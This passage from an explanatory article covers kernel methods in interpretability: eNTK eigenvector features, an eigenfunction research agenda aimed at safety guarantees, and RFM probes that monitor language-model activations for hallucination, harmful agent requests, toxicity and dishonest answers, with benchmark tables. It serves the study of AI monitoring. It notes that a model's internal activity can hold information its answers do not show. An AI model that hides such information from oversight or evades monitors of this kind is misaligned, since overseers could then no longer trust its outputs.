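Lin did not compare the method with sparse autoencoders, the more usual tool. The 1,024 passages contain about 65,000 tokens, which is probably too few to train one. The eNTK's ability to work with so little text is an advantage. But a sparse autoencoder trained on other text could be applied to the same passages, and until someone tries this, nobody knows whether the eNTK finds anything that current tools miss.

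The experiment also used only a very small model and very simple stories, and it establishes only correlations, because Lin did not change the model's activity along any of the directions to see whether its grammar changed. Larger models would be a harder test of the computation. The idea should also be tested on less obvious features, since balancing the passages between parts of speech made grammar one of the main ways they differed.

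### Eigenfunctions as a definition of "feature"

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), by Greenspan, Berman and colleagues including Lin, aims to build a more general theory on this idea. It proposes treating a kernel's eigenfunctions as features. An eigenfunction is the counterpart of an eigenvector, defined over all possible inputs. A function φ is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ if averaging K(x, x′)φ(x′) over every possible x′ gives λφ(x).

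A kernel and a distribution of inputs together determine the eigenfunctions, up to sign and scale, as long as no two have the same eigenvalue. The kernel alone does not single out any features. When several eigenfunctions share an eigenvalue, any mixture of them is equally valid. Something close to this happened in modular addition, where recovering the waves required an added assumption about smoothness.

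The eigenvalues rank the features. For the tangent kernel, a large eigenvalue means that the network learns the corresponding function quickly during training. For the Gaussian-process kernel of a random network, it means that the network's output varies a lot along that function before training. Discarding the features whose eigenvalues fall below a chosen cutoff gives a coarser description of the network, much as temperature and pressure describe a gas without describing its individual molecules. Physicists call the mathematics of such simplifications renormalization.

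Greenspan and colleagues hope this will eventually lead to guarantees, ideally proofs that no change confined to the discarded features would alter a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. Such proofs would help AI safety by limiting how much dangerous behaviour could go undetected in details that researchers had ignored. The team expects the first proofs to be for toy models, and presents the plan as a research agenda.

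A feature with a small eigenvalue can still be important, however. In the two-point example with labels of 1 and −1, the whole score comes from the pattern with the smaller eigenvalue, so keeping only the other pattern would give a score of 0. Greenspan and colleagues recognize that relevance depends on the behaviour being studied, and treat the ranking by eigenvalue as a first approximation. The fragile but useful features that Tsilivis and Kempe found in image kernels are another reason to be cautious about this ranking.

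Greenspan and colleagues also ask whether kernel features could capture structure that sparse autoencoders cannot. The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend on how many it can have. A small one may have a single feature for scientists, which a larger one splits into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, and the method doesn't determine which size is right. Training a second autoencoder on the same data can also give a different set of features. Eigenvectors have neither problem in quite this form, because the same network and inputs always give the same eigenvectors, and computing more of them adds new ones without splitting the old ones.

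But eigenvectors are always at right angles to one another, and features that people care about often overlap. Plural words in Lin's stories, for instance, are mostly nouns or pronouns. A sparse autoencoder can assign "plural" and "noun" partly similar directions, while an eigenvector method may have to mix the two features. Each method may well find things the other misses. Greenspan and colleagues leave open whether this is so, and Lin's experiments don't settle it.

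### Recursive feature machines as probes

The second method starts with a chosen concept, such as toxicity. Researchers collect toxic and harmless messages, run them through a language model, and record its activity in each layer. They then train a recursive feature machine (RFM) to predict the label from the activity in one layer. The RFM repeatedly reweights its inputs by its average gradient outer product (AGOP). The leading eigenvector of the final AGOP is the direction of activity that most affects the RFM's prediction, and researchers use it as the concept's direction in that layer. Another small model can combine the results from all the layers.

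Most probes are linear, but an RFM can find some directions that a linear probe cannot. Suppose a concept is present when the activity in some direction is 2 or −2 and absent when it is 0. A straight line fitted to these points is flat, so a linear probe misses the direction. An RFM can fit a function that falls between −2 and 0 and rises between 0 and 2. The AGOP still finds the direction because it is built from products of slopes, and the squares of these slopes do not cancel as the slopes themselves do.

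The method uses the language model only as a source of numbers. The RFM is a true kernel machine, but the method does not require the language model to resemble one, or ordinary networks to learn features the way RFMs do. The kernel table is also small, because it covers only the labelled examples. With 500 examples it has 250,000 entries, regardless of how many parameters the language model has.

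Mikhail Belkin, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and two colleagues published the method in *Science* in February 2026. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), they found directions for 512 concepts, including fears, moods and places. Finding and using a direction took fewer than 500 training examples and less than a minute on a single GPU. Cheng and colleagues list two more 2026 papers that apply RFMs to monitoring or controlling AI models.

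### How well the probes detect problems

Such probes can be used to detect when a model makes things up. On HaluEval, a benchmark for recognizing fabricated content, RFM probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B scored 93.8%, and linear logistic probes scored 93.5%. GPT-4o, a much larger model that judged the text directly, scored 65.2%.

Almost all of the improvement over GPT-4o therefore came from using a trained probe, and very little from using a kernel machine. Results on three other benchmarks are mostly similar. AgentHarm tests for harmful requests to AI agents, ToxicChat for toxic messages in conversations with chatbots, and TruthGen for dishonest answers. Belkin's team tried several versions of each probe, using either the best single layer or a combination of layers. The table gives the highest F1 score among versions that included an RFM and among those that used only linear or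 logistic regression. F1 is high only if a detector finds most of the problem cases and raises few false alarms. The last column gives the score when the language model itself judged the text.

| Benchmark | Language model | Best with an RFM | Best linear or logistic | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.815 | 0.798 | 0.575 |
| AgentHarm | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.850 | 0.825 | 0.426 |
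| AgentHarm | Gemma-2-9B | 0.788 | 0.759 | 0.023 |
| ToxicChat | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.729 | 0.687 | 0.426 |
| ToxicChat | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.751 | 0.754 | 0.588 |
| ToxicChat | Gemma-2-9B | 0.705 | 0.710 | 0.588 |
| TruthGen | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.890 | 0.887 | 0.845 |
| TruthGen | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.909 | 0.907 | 0.892 |
| TruthGen | Gemma-2-9B | 0.888 | 0.885 | 0.887 |

The RFM versions scored higher in seven of the nine comparisons. Their lead was 1.7 to 2.9 points on AgentHarm, where they helped most consistently, and at most 0.3 points on TruthGen. No single version was best throughout. The one that used RFMs both within layers and to combine them scored only 0.689 on AgentHarm with the smaller Llama, well below the best linear probe. Someone choosing a version in advance could easily lose more from a bad choice than RFMs would add.

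A method based on principal components did much worse on harmful and toxic text. With the smaller Llama it scored 0.667 on AgentHarm and 0.160 on ToxicChat, though it reached 0.850 on TruthGen. The main variations in a model's activity may have little to do with toxicity, and labels help a probe ignore the unrelated ones. Sparse autoencoders also learn without labels, so they probably have the same weakness, though the team's tables do not include one. They are more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, since simpler methods that use labelled examples tend to beat them at detecting known concepts.

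The comparison with judges makes the probes look somewhat better than they are, because a probe learns from labelled examples of the task while a judge has only its instructions. GPT-4o scored just 0.127 on AgentHarm, which suggests it flagged hardly anything, and different instructions might have changed that. On ToxicChat, GPT-4o scored 0.544, while a small model trained specifically to detect toxicity scored 0.772 and beat every probe. GPT-4o did better on TruthGen, at 0.899, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written many of the answers, which may have helped it. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and current models would probably be much better judges.

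Even so, a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model recognized toxic text much better than the model itself did when it judged the same text. The model's activity evidently contained information that its answers did not fully reflect. Belkin's team takes this as a reason to monitor models' internal activity as well as what they write.

A probe can succeed even if the model does not rely on the direction the probe found. Toxic messages might tend to be short or badly spelled, and a probe could pick up on those properties instead. In other experiments, the team changed the activity along such directions, which tests more directly what the directions do. A reliable correlation may be enough for monitoring, but it has to hold for messages unlike those in the training set, because a monitor is most needed when a model does something new.

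An RFM probe also requires someone to think of the concept first. The labels give the probe a meaning from the start, but it will not reveal a kind of misbehaviour for which there are no examples. Lin's method can suggest directions that nobody had in mind, although a person then has to work out what they mean.

The eNTK requires the model's weights, and a probe requires the activity in each layer. Belkin's team therefore could not test closed models such as Claude, and only the developers of the most capable models can find out whether RFM probes work on them.
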